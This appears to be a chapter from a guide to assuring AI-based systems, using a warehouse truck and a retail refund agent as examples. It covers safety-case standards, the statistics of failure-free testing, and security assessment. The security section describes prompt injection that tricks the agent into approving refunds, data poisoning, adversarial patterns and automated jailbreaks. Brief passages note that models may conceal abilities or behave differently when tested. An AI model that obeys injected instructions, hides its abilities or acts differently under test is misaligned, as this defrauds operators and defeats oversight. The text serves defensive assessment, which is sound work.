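### DNV-RP-0671 and modular claims

The truck's manufacturer may have bought the camera, the network and the brakes from three companies, none of which wants to show its designs to the others. DNV-RP-0671, from September 2023, is meant for this situation. Its process has four steps: describe the system and what its stakeholders need, plan how to support the resulting claims, gather the evidence, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not cover companies' management systems.

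In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, DNV researchers McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe their team's attempt to write one large assurance case for a self-navigating ferry. The case needed too many parts and connections, and the companies involved were not necessarily willing to share the details. The team therefore divided the ferry into modules and wrote a contract for each, containing a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds.

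For the truck, the brake supplier might guarantee a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, assuming a dry floor and a load of at most 1,000 kilograms. To test such contracts, McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend asking whether a guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true, and whether one supplier's guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. For example, the camera supplier might guarantee an average of 10 pictures a second, while the network's developer assumes that a picture arrives every tenth of a second. Both suppliers may have sound evidence, but the truck may still brake too late.

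Modules also let assessors start with the parts they are least certain about. The ferry had thousands of components, and the team concentrated on the new navigation software because the positioning system already had a good record.

The main weakness is the lack of a fixed standard of proof. McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid safety integrity levels (SILs), arguing that technology now changes too fast for past experience to show how much rigour is enough. They want assessors to judge directly whether the evidence is strong and objective. They are honest about the state of knowledge, but two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same truck, and a buyer couldn't compare their results as they could SIL ratings. In the presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, Hafver (2025), also of DNV, lists limited experience and knowledge among the challenges of AI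 assurance.

Dividing the work also does not guarantee that anyone has found all the assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that listing them all requires strong knowledge of the technology, which comes only from assuring the whole system.

### UL 4600 and its lists of prompts

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. It is published by UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit related to the testing firm UL. The standard contains long lists of topics, called prompts, that the safety case has to address where they apply, but it does not prescribe a design. The chapters of *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (Koopman, 2022) give an idea of the range, from hazards and interaction with people to data, software tools and maintenance.

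These lists help developers avoid forgetting something. For example, an engineer who has spent a year on the camera network may never have thought about who cleans the lens. But a list can also encourage developers to stop thinking once they have answered each prompt. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add their own items.

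The truck's manufacturer would have to add many prompts. The first edition of UL 4600 used light road vehicles as its example. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) states that many of the prompts also suit other ground vehicles, but that nobody tried to write extensive lists for those vehicles. The third edition added examples for road haulage, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), but these are of limited help with pallets and narrow aisles. The standard also excludes most of information security, though it covers physical attacks on sensors.

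Buyers may misunderstand who has checked the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer's company. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team do the detailed technical assessment. A buyer who sees a claim of conformity should therefore ask whether anyone outside the company has judged the evidence.

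An assessor can combine the three methods. UL 4600 helps find missing subjects, DNV-RP-0671 helps divide the work between suppliers, and AMLAS gives the most detailed way to examine the network.

### How assessors attack an argument

Assessors do better to take each claim in a safety case and imagine how it could be false than to follow the case from top to bottom. The author has arranged the case to persuade, so a reader who follows it in order tends to find it convincing.

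Assessors often find an assumption that nobody wrote down. The truck's 7-metre requirement depends on the person being visible from 7 metres away. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres ahead, the truck needs at least 3 metres to stop, so it will hit them even if every component works perfectly. Improving the network cannot prevent this. The manufacturer could make the truck slow to 1 metre per second near the ends of aisles, where it would stop within 1 metre under good conditions, or explicitly exclude such cases from the claim.

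Evidence may also come from the wrong operating conditions, like the crouching scenes in bright light. Simulators are a common source of this problem. Borg and colleagues concluded from SMIRK that simulated training data are particularly limited as examples of things that are not pedestrians. A simulator includes the coats on hooks, mannequins and posters of people found in a warehouse only if someone has programmed them.

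Some safety arguments rely on a person to do something that person can't do. In the safety case for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues treated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver could brake. That is reasonable for a system that assists a driver, but if a manufacturer copied SMIRK's requirements for a driverless truck, they would still assume that a driver could brake.

The problem is harder to see when the person exists. The retailer's case for the refund agent relies on an employee to approve refunds above £100. If that employee has to approve 600 of them in an eight-hour shift, each gets 48 seconds, and after weeks of sensible recommendations from the agent, the employee may approve them almost automatically. Hawkins and colleagues say developers should consider this tendency, known as automation bias, when they decide how well the learned component must perform. An assessor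 can test for it by adding invalid refunds to the queue and counting how many the employee rejects.

### The Nimrod safety case and confirmation bias

A more general weakness of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the author knows the conclusion before starting. Someone whose job is to show that the truck is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away the rest.

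The classic case is the Nimrod, a UK Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the firm QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

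Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became largely paperwork. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

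That conclusion supports both critics and defenders of safety cases. Critics can point out that four years of work produced false confidence, and that an independent adviser didn't prevent it. Defenders can reply that the inquiry blamed how people did the work, and thought that the same method, used properly, would have saved 14 lives. The defenders have the better argument, but only if assessors can tell a careful case from a careless one that may look just as thorough.

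*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends that a safety case include "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. In workshops held for the paper, outside experts looked for them. For an autonomous truck, one defeater might be "the network's training data included no crouching workers in dim light". The developer must then produce evidence against it, change the design or admit that the doubt remains.

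Assessors can also write their own list of ways the truck could kill someone before they read the manufacturer's case. If the case omits several of them, its author probably assumed the truck was safe and then looked for support. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that some uncertainty about AI-based autonomous systems will always remain, and they want developers to be open about how strong or weak each claim is. Assessors have reason to doubt a case that reports no weak claims about a neural network.

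### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The top claim in a safety case for a general-purpose model is hard to write because the model has no single intended use or set of operating conditions. "The model is safe" is too vague to test, and "the model is safe in every use" is almost certainly false, because with millions of users, some will find a harmful use. A list of approved uses would be more precise but would leave out most of what customers do with the model.

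As of 2026, none of the three methods solves this problem. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional models such as image classifiers, not large language models, and UL 4600 is about vehicles. DNV-RP-0671 is broader, and Operations Engineer's summary of it, *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, gives customer-support chatbots as an example of a system that contains AI. But the summary adds that an AI component's effects on people can be understood only at the level of the complete system, and a general-purpose model is a component of thousands of systems.

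Developers can make the claim manageable by limiting it to certain harms. A company covered by the Illinois law, for instance, could claim that its model won't contribute to a catastrophe as that law defines one. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, citing tests in which experts tried hard to bring them out. An assessor should ask how hard the experts tried, which tools they used, and whether the model could have concealed its abilities. This argument weakens as models become more capable.

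Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent people from using that ability, or that monitoring will detect misuse before it causes serious harm. This safety case depends on how well the safeguards resist deliberate attack. It also depends on who holds the model, because a developer that publishes the parameters can no longer monitor use or stop people from removing the safeguards.

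A safety case about catastrophes doesn't cover refunds, so the retailer has to write its own case for the complete refund agent. Contracts between modules are a good way to organise it. The retailer needs no guarantee from the model's developer about the £100 limit, because the payment software enforces it. The claim that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of valid requests depends on the model, but few developers would guarantee that rate for a refund policy they haven't read.

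The retailer therefore has to support that claim with its own tests and payment logs, and state that it assumes the model stays the same.

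## Working out how much testing a safety claim needs

The truck's camera network may miss at most one person in 10 million, but it failed in 0.1% of its test sequences. That rate is 10,000 times too high, and more tests of the same version won't help. If the manufacturer improves the network and the new version misses nobody in testing, the assessor then has to work out how much that result proves, a calculation the safety case left unfinished.

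### The bound from a test without failures

Let p be the probability that the truck misses a person in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants the largest p that could still plausibly produce a clean result, and the usual convention is to stop at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

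n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean encounters, then, the assessor can claim a miss rate below about 1%. To support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, the assessor solves for n instead:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, or 2,995 whole encounters

Claims about failures per hour work the same way. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T = 2.996 / λ. For a rate of one failure per million hours, T is about 3 million hours, so one truck would have to run nonstop for 342 years.

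| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of valid requests | 299 requests | Perhaps a day |
| The truck misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 | 2,995 encounters | 12.5 days at 10 encounters an hour |
| The truck misses fewer than 1 person in 10 million | About 30 million encounters | 342 years at the same rate |
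| The truck has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours | About 3 million hours | 342 years, or 3.4 years for 100 trucks |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free result would occur at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the truck is good enough.

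If the network misses one person during testing, the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 encounters, and if it misses two, the claim needs about 6,300. The manufacturer can't fix the fault and carry on counting, because the earlier encounters tested a different network. Even a good truck can fail this test. If its network misses only 1 person in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, it still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 encounters.

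Repeated attempts are a more serious problem for the assessor. A network that is just bad enough to fail the claim has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. An assessor who sees only the successful run can't detect this, which is another reason to ask for the failed and abandoned runs.

### Why testing alone can't support the highest claims

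Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure, so observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

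They also considered whether steady debugging would reach the target faster. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures that testers can see.

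Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded that the programs fail independently would calculate about 3 joint failures in 100 million hours, when the true rate is over 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. The same objection applies to a truck with several networks that vote.

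They concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up proving them by experiment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4 but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by such testing. Demonstrating even the least strict SIL 4 target would take about 34,000 years of failure-free running.

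### What driverless mileage shows by 2026

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula above, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. Injuries are about 70 times more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

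Those are minimum figures for cars that never fail. If the cars do cause deaths, showing that they cause 20% fewer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone.

Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Over that distance it had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It still doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it says the mileage is too low for statistical significance. So the RAND argument has held up for deaths, but the mileage is now more than enough for injuries, partly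 because a 95% reduction takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% one.

An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, points the same way. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Most of the work went into deciding what counts as a crash, because companies had to report even minor scrapes. The researchers judged that people would have reported to the police only 22% of the 736 reported crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They couldn't calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their mileage.

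An assessor should be careful about what to conclude from these miles. Waymo pools the results of many software releases, so the total is weaker evidence about the release now on the road. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The evidence also arrived only after the cars were carrying passengers, so a truck manufacturer that wants a certificate before its first sale has no such record.

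### Tests that resemble each other

The 3/n formula assumes independent encounters, which real test programmes seldom provide. Suppose the manufacturer collects 3,000 encounters in 100 sessions of 30. Within a session, the same actor wears the same coat under the same lamps. If the network detects the actor once, it will probably do so again, so the thirtieth encounter adds little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if encounters in a session are unrelated and 1 if they all have the same result. For sessions of m encounters with correlation r, the usual correction is

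effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 encounters are equivalent to 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194 independent ones, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. To get back to 0.1% with sessions of this kind, the manufacturer would need more than 46,000 encounters. It could reach the same bound with far fewer encounters by holding more sessions and keeping each one short.

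The correction is approximate, and the correlation is hard to estimate because a run without any misses doesn't show whether misses cluster. The assessor has to estimate it from other data, such as how much the distance at which the network first detects a person varies within and between sessions. If no such data exist, it is safest to count each session as one test, which gives a bound of about 3%.

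*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses this problem for driverless cars and finds, counterintuitively, that some failures during testing can allow confidence in a reliability bound to keep growing towards certainty. This is probably because a long run without failures is ambiguous, since the tests may just be repeating each other, whereas occasional scattered failures suggest that the tests are sampling different situations.

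### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose the network misses 0.1% of people by day and 2% at night, when the warehouse dims its lamps. If a tenth of the encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The warehouse then adds a second night shift, so that half the encounters happen at night:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%

The miss rate has more than tripled, although the network has not changed and both lighting levels were within the agreed operating conditions. An overall rate is therefore valid only for the mix of conditions used to calculate it. The assessor should ask for separate results for each condition, and for the mix that the manufacturer assumed.

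Setting a separate bound for each condition takes many more encounters. If only 300 of 3,000 clean encounters took place at night, the bound for night work is 1%, compared with 0.1% for all encounters together. The manufacturer would need 108 × 2,995 encounters, or about 323,000, to show fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 in each of the safety case's 108 combinations of posture, clothing, lighting and concealment. In practice it has to decide which combinations are dangerous enough to need their own bound, and the hazard analysis is the best guide to that.

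### Targeted scenarios and simulation

Most encounters in a warehouse are easy, so random testing mostly covers situations that the network already handles. Testers can instead look for difficult ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated version of the University of Michigan's test track.

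Researchers tested driving software on 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. From 11,701 real examples of cutting in, they worked out how hard the following driver has to brake, then created 36 test cases with extra weight on the dangerous ones. The software failed a skill if it collided in any of that skill's cases, and it passed 6 of the 14. It hit nobody in 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Averaging the two results would have hidden this specific weakness.

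Targeted tests are good at finding faults but don't by themselves give a failure rate. Even if the 36 cut-in cases without a collision had been a random sample, they would only have ruled out a collision rate above 8%.

To estimate a rate, Liu and colleagues used a second kind of test, in which simulated traffic behaves dangerously more often than real traffic does and the analysis corrects for the exaggeration. Applied to the truck, it could work like this. Say that 1 real encounter in 1,000 involves a worker crouching in dim light, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 2. Each miss of such a worker then counts as only 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a miss. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 50 of these misses and no others, the estimated miss rate is

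50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Without the exaggeration, the same 10,000 encounters would probably have produced no misses at all.

For Autoware.Universe, the method gave a rate of about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also showed that the software sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, which its developers then fixed.

Simulation is also attractive because it is fast. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can demonstrate very high reliability for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. The truck meets only 10 people an hour. If each computer simulates one encounter per second, 30 million encounters take about 347 days on one computer, or about eight hours on a thousand. But the encounters need to differ from each other, and a thousand computers replaying variations on the same few scenes will run into the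 correlation problem on a much larger scale.

The result also depends on how accurate the simulator is. If crouching in dim light is really ten times as common as it is in the simulator, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate. Liu and colleagues' simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real crash records. This close match suggests that the simulated drivers behave realistically, but it doesn't show that a camera network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, which matters more for the truck.

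A direct way to check the simulator is to stage several hundred encounters in the warehouse, recreate each one in simulation, and compare the results one by one. Comparing totals isn't enough, because the network could miss 10 people in the real encounters and 10 in the simulated ones, but not the same 10. The simulator's average would then be right even though it got individual encounters wrong, and that average may well be wrong in the next warehouse.

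### Counting what the assessor already knows

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list, argues against Kalra and Paddock that nobody builds a truck at random and then drives it around to find out whether it is safe. Its writer, who works on statistical assessment, says the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already had from the way the vehicle was developed.

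Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The assessor expresses earlier confidence as probabilities for different failure rates, called a prior, and updates them with the test results. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor can honestly supply that. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one limited statement from the assessor, such as being 80% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

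For a clean test of the claim "fewer than 1 miss in 1,000", the least favourable prior is easy to work out. It puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable network is hardest to expose. After n clean encounters, the confidence in the claim is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

With n = 1,731, this is 0.8 × 0.841 / (0.8 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.177), or 95%. The earlier evidence reduces the requirement from 2,995 encounters to 1,731. If the assessor starts at 90% confidence, about 830 are enough. Starting at 50% requires about 3,270, which is more than the ordinary calculation requires.

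AI systems fail in operation, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests in which failures occur. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure over a future period, which a warehouse owner may find more useful than a failure rate.

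*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that relatively high prior confidence could make the testing of driverless vehicles feasible. This is true, but the prior confidence must then be justified, because an assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests at all. Justifying it is hard for neural networks, which lack conventional software's long record. For the truck's real target, starting with 80% confidence in a rate ten times better than required reduces the encounters needed from 30 million to about 17 million, which is still impractical on a warehouse floor. The mailing-list message also acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

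Recent work tries to get more evidence from operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer releases vehicles in stages and uses each stage's safe operation to justify the next. Other researchers apply evidence from an old version to a new one, under assumptions such as that the change was an improvement. An assessor should test that assumption, especially after retraining.

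The certified laser scanner is probably still the most practical choice for the truck, because the manufacturer then doesn't have to prove a miss rate of one in 10 million for a neural network.

### General-purpose models and the validity of benchmarks

The retailer can easily test the claim that its refund agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of valid requests. It can draw 2,000 valid requests at random from its logs and have people check the agent's decisions. If the agent wrongly refused 12 of them, the observed rate is 0.6% and the 95% upper bound is 0.97%, so the claim just passes. With 13 wrongful refusals, the bound is 1.03% and the claim fails.

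This works because the logs are a sample of real customer questions. The developer of the underlying language model has no equivalent sample, since its customers use the model for thousands of purposes and the mix changes constantly. It doesn't even know how many kinds of use it would have to test. Developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that someone thought to ask. A model that fails on 1% of benchmark questions might fail on 0.1% or 10% of what a particular business needs, and making the benchmark longer won't settle which.

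Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability they are meant to measure. Published questions often end up in training data, and a model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a benchmark's answers and can solve 80% of new questions. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%. Assessors can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. For the refund agent, they should use conversations that the retailer's engineers did not have when adjusting it.

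Grading is another source of error, because checking thousands of conversations by hand is slow and assessors often use a second language model as the grader. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1% of valid requests. The grader catches 80% of these mistakes but also objects to 3% of the agent's correct decisions. It will report

0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 3% = 3.8%

Most of the reported mistakes are correct decisions that the grader wrongly flagged. The assessor can correct the figure if the grader's error rates are known precisely, but a small error in those rates can change the result a lot. If the assessor assumes that the grader flags 3.5% of correct decisions when it actually flags 3%, the corrected estimate drops from 1% to about 0.35%. For rare failures, it is better to have people review every case the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it passes, to find out what it misses.

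Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, even when a person would consider the two requests identical. Testing different phrasings is therefore useful, and it also shows whether the agent treats customers who write badly worse than those who write well. But if an assessor has a language model rephrase each of 100 refund requests 30 ways, the arithmetic is the same as for the truck's 100 sessions. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same request, the 3,000 conversations provide about as much evidence as 194 independent ones. Even with no failures, that would not support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

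Models also sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes as increasingly common, so they may behave differently in an assessment than with customers. The assessor can partly check for this in the refund agent by comparing its test results with the retailer's logs. If the agent refuses 0.5% of valid requests in the tests but 3% in ordinary conversations, the assessor should rely on the logged rate and find out how the tests differed.

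## Assessing security against deliberate attack

Failure rates from tests and logs describe situations that arise by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the situation. Suppose the truck's camera network misses only one person in 10 million, but someone finds a printed pattern that makes it miss anyone who wears it. The pattern has no visible effect on the measured rate because almost nobody in an ordinary warehouse wears it, yet anyone who does is in danger at every encounter with the truck.

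The refund agent has a similar weakness. A fraudster can send it a message with a hidden instruction to approve a refund, worded as if it came from the retailer. If one wording in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who tries 2,995 wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. By the same calculation, 2,995 clean encounters supported a claim that the truck misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. But the fraudster needs only one success and can then repeat it from 500 stolen accounts in a night, which costs the retailer £30,000 at £60 a refund.

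A security assessor therefore has to find out how hard the rare failure is to discover and how much harm an attacker could do with it.

### Classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a widely used vocabulary for these attacks. It separates predictive AI, such as the truck's network, from generative AI, such as the refund agent's language model. It then classifies attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Four classes of attack matter most here.

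| Class | What the attacker does | The truck | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs (evasion) | Changes what a finished model receives, so that it gives a wrong answer | A printed pattern hides a worker | A barely visible change to a photograph makes the model report a damaged parcel |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model itself | Mislabelled images train the network to ignore people who wear a certain symbol | Planted conversations train the agent to accept a certain excuse |
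| Extraction | Uses the model's answers to copy it or to recover private data | A competitor copies the network by recording its answers to many images | A stranger obtains another customer's address |
| Prompt injection | Puts instructions into text that a language model reads | Doesn't apply | A customer's message contains instructions to pay |

Altered inputs also cause errors outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made vision systems misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, and others that made self-driving vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. An attacker could also cause the opposite error in the truck, using a pattern that the network misclassifies as a person. Every truck that passed the pattern would stop, with its braking system working as designed.

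Poisoning is hard to detect by testing, because a poisoned model can behave normally until its input contains the attacker's chosen trigger. Assessors therefore have to rely partly on records of where the training data came from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested poisoning attacks may be easier than people had believed.

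Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form and cannot reliably distinguish which to follow. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in material the model will process later, such as a delivery note or an attached document, so an honest customer's conversation can trigger the attack.

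### What is worth attacking, and by whom

The assessment starts with a threat model, which lists what attackers might want, who they might be and how they could reach it. The retailer needs to protect its money, its customer records and the agent's instructions. Its likely attackers include organised fraudsters, opportunistic customers and an employee who can edit those instructions.

At the warehouse, a takeover of the server that distributes software updates is probably a worse threat than the patterned jacket. The attacker could disable the brakes of the whole fleet from another country, while someone using the jacket must enter the building and can endanger people with only one truck at a time. The assessor should divide time among threats based on their likelihood and potential harm rather than how vivid they seem.

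ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires organisations to analyse the threats to their AI systems and recommends that their threat models cover attacks specific to AI. Organisations must repeat the threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the system doesn't need. If the retailer's language model can read web pages but doesn't need to do so to handle refunds, switching that ability off removes one place where an attacker could leave instructions for it.

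### Accounts, servers and suppliers

An attacker who steals a supervisor's password doesn't need to deceive the refund agent. The assessor therefore checks conventional security before anything specific to AI. This includes who can log in, whether former employees still have access, how quickly the company installs software updates, and whether it can restore its systems after an attack. For the truck, it also includes the security of the wireless connection.

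For AI systems, ETSI also requires an inventory of models, data and prompts, and separate development environments where staff have only the access they need. Developers who supply model components must publish a cryptographic hash for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The assessor can calculate the hash of the network on a truck in Hall A and compare it with the published code for version 4.2. A match shows that nobody has swapped the file since the manufacturer published the code, but it can't reveal earlier poisoning.

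The retailer can't inspect its supplier's training data, but ETSI requires it to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. A supplier that knows of a threat it can't fix must tell the retailer. The assessor should ask to see any such warnings and how the retailer responded.

### Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Developers can defend a model, for example by training it on known attacks, filtering incoming messages and checking its answers before they go out. These defences make attacks harder, but none is reliable enough to depend on alone. EN 304 223 acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite such controls.

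It is safer to assume that someone will eventually control the refund agent's decisions, and to limit what those decisions can do. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its job. If the order database returns only the logged-in customer's records, no message can make the agent disclose anyone else's. If the payment software enforces the £100 limit, the agent can't refund more than that, however a message is worded.

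An assessor can test these limits without a language model. A short program takes the agent's place and requests every action the agent should never take, such as a refund of £101, a second refund for the same item, or access to a stranger's order. The payment and order systems should refuse every request. This is a conventional software test with definite results, which remain valid when the supplier changes the model, provided the tools and permissions stay the same.

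The limits don't stop a fraudster from persuading the agent to refund a genuine £60 order that arrived in perfect condition. The retailer can cap refunds per customer and watch for sudden increases, which reduces the loss but will inconvenience a few honest customers.

Human approval needs protection too. If the employee who approves large refunds sees only the agent's summary of the case, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the employee reads. The approval screen should take the order, delivery record and refund history directly from the database.

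The equivalent limit for the truck is its certified laser scanner, which a printed pattern does not affect. The assessor must still check who can change the scanner's settings.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, skilled people try to make the system fail. The assessor and client first agree what counts as success, how much the testers may know and how long they have. Testers who know how the defences work usually find more weaknesses than those who don't. Giving them that knowledge is reasonable because real attackers can spend months working it out.

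The truck's testers might use a copy of the network on a computer to look for patterns, then print the best ones and try them in Hall A from several distances and angles. A pattern that works on a screen may fail on a creased jacket under warehouse lamps, so on-screen tests alone can make the network look less secure than it is. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Testers might try ten patterns from published research, see them all fail and conclude that the network is secure, even though those patterns were designed against other networks.

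For the refund agent, the testers should cover every route by which text reaches the model, including emails, attachments and order notes. They can use software to search for weaknesses. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produced "universal jailbreaks" even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's safeguards for many different requests.

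EN 304 223 requires a security assessment before release, but only recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A company could therefore test its own system and still conform. A buyer who sees a claim of conformity should ask who did the testing.

### What a report of no successful attacks supports

If testers attack the refund agent 3,000 times without success, the result shows only that these testers failed against this version with the knowledge, tools and time they had. The 3/n formula can't turn this result into a 0.1% bound on the success rate of future attacks, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try.

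AISI's tests in late 2026 show how quickly such a result can go out of date. AISI spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network followed many recommended practices and, unlike earlier AISI ranges, had no deliberately planted way in.

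| Attacking model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No success in any attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Success in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Success in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An assessor using only GPT-5.6 Sol would have correctly reported that no attack succeeded, but the next two OpenAI models in the test broke into the same network every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

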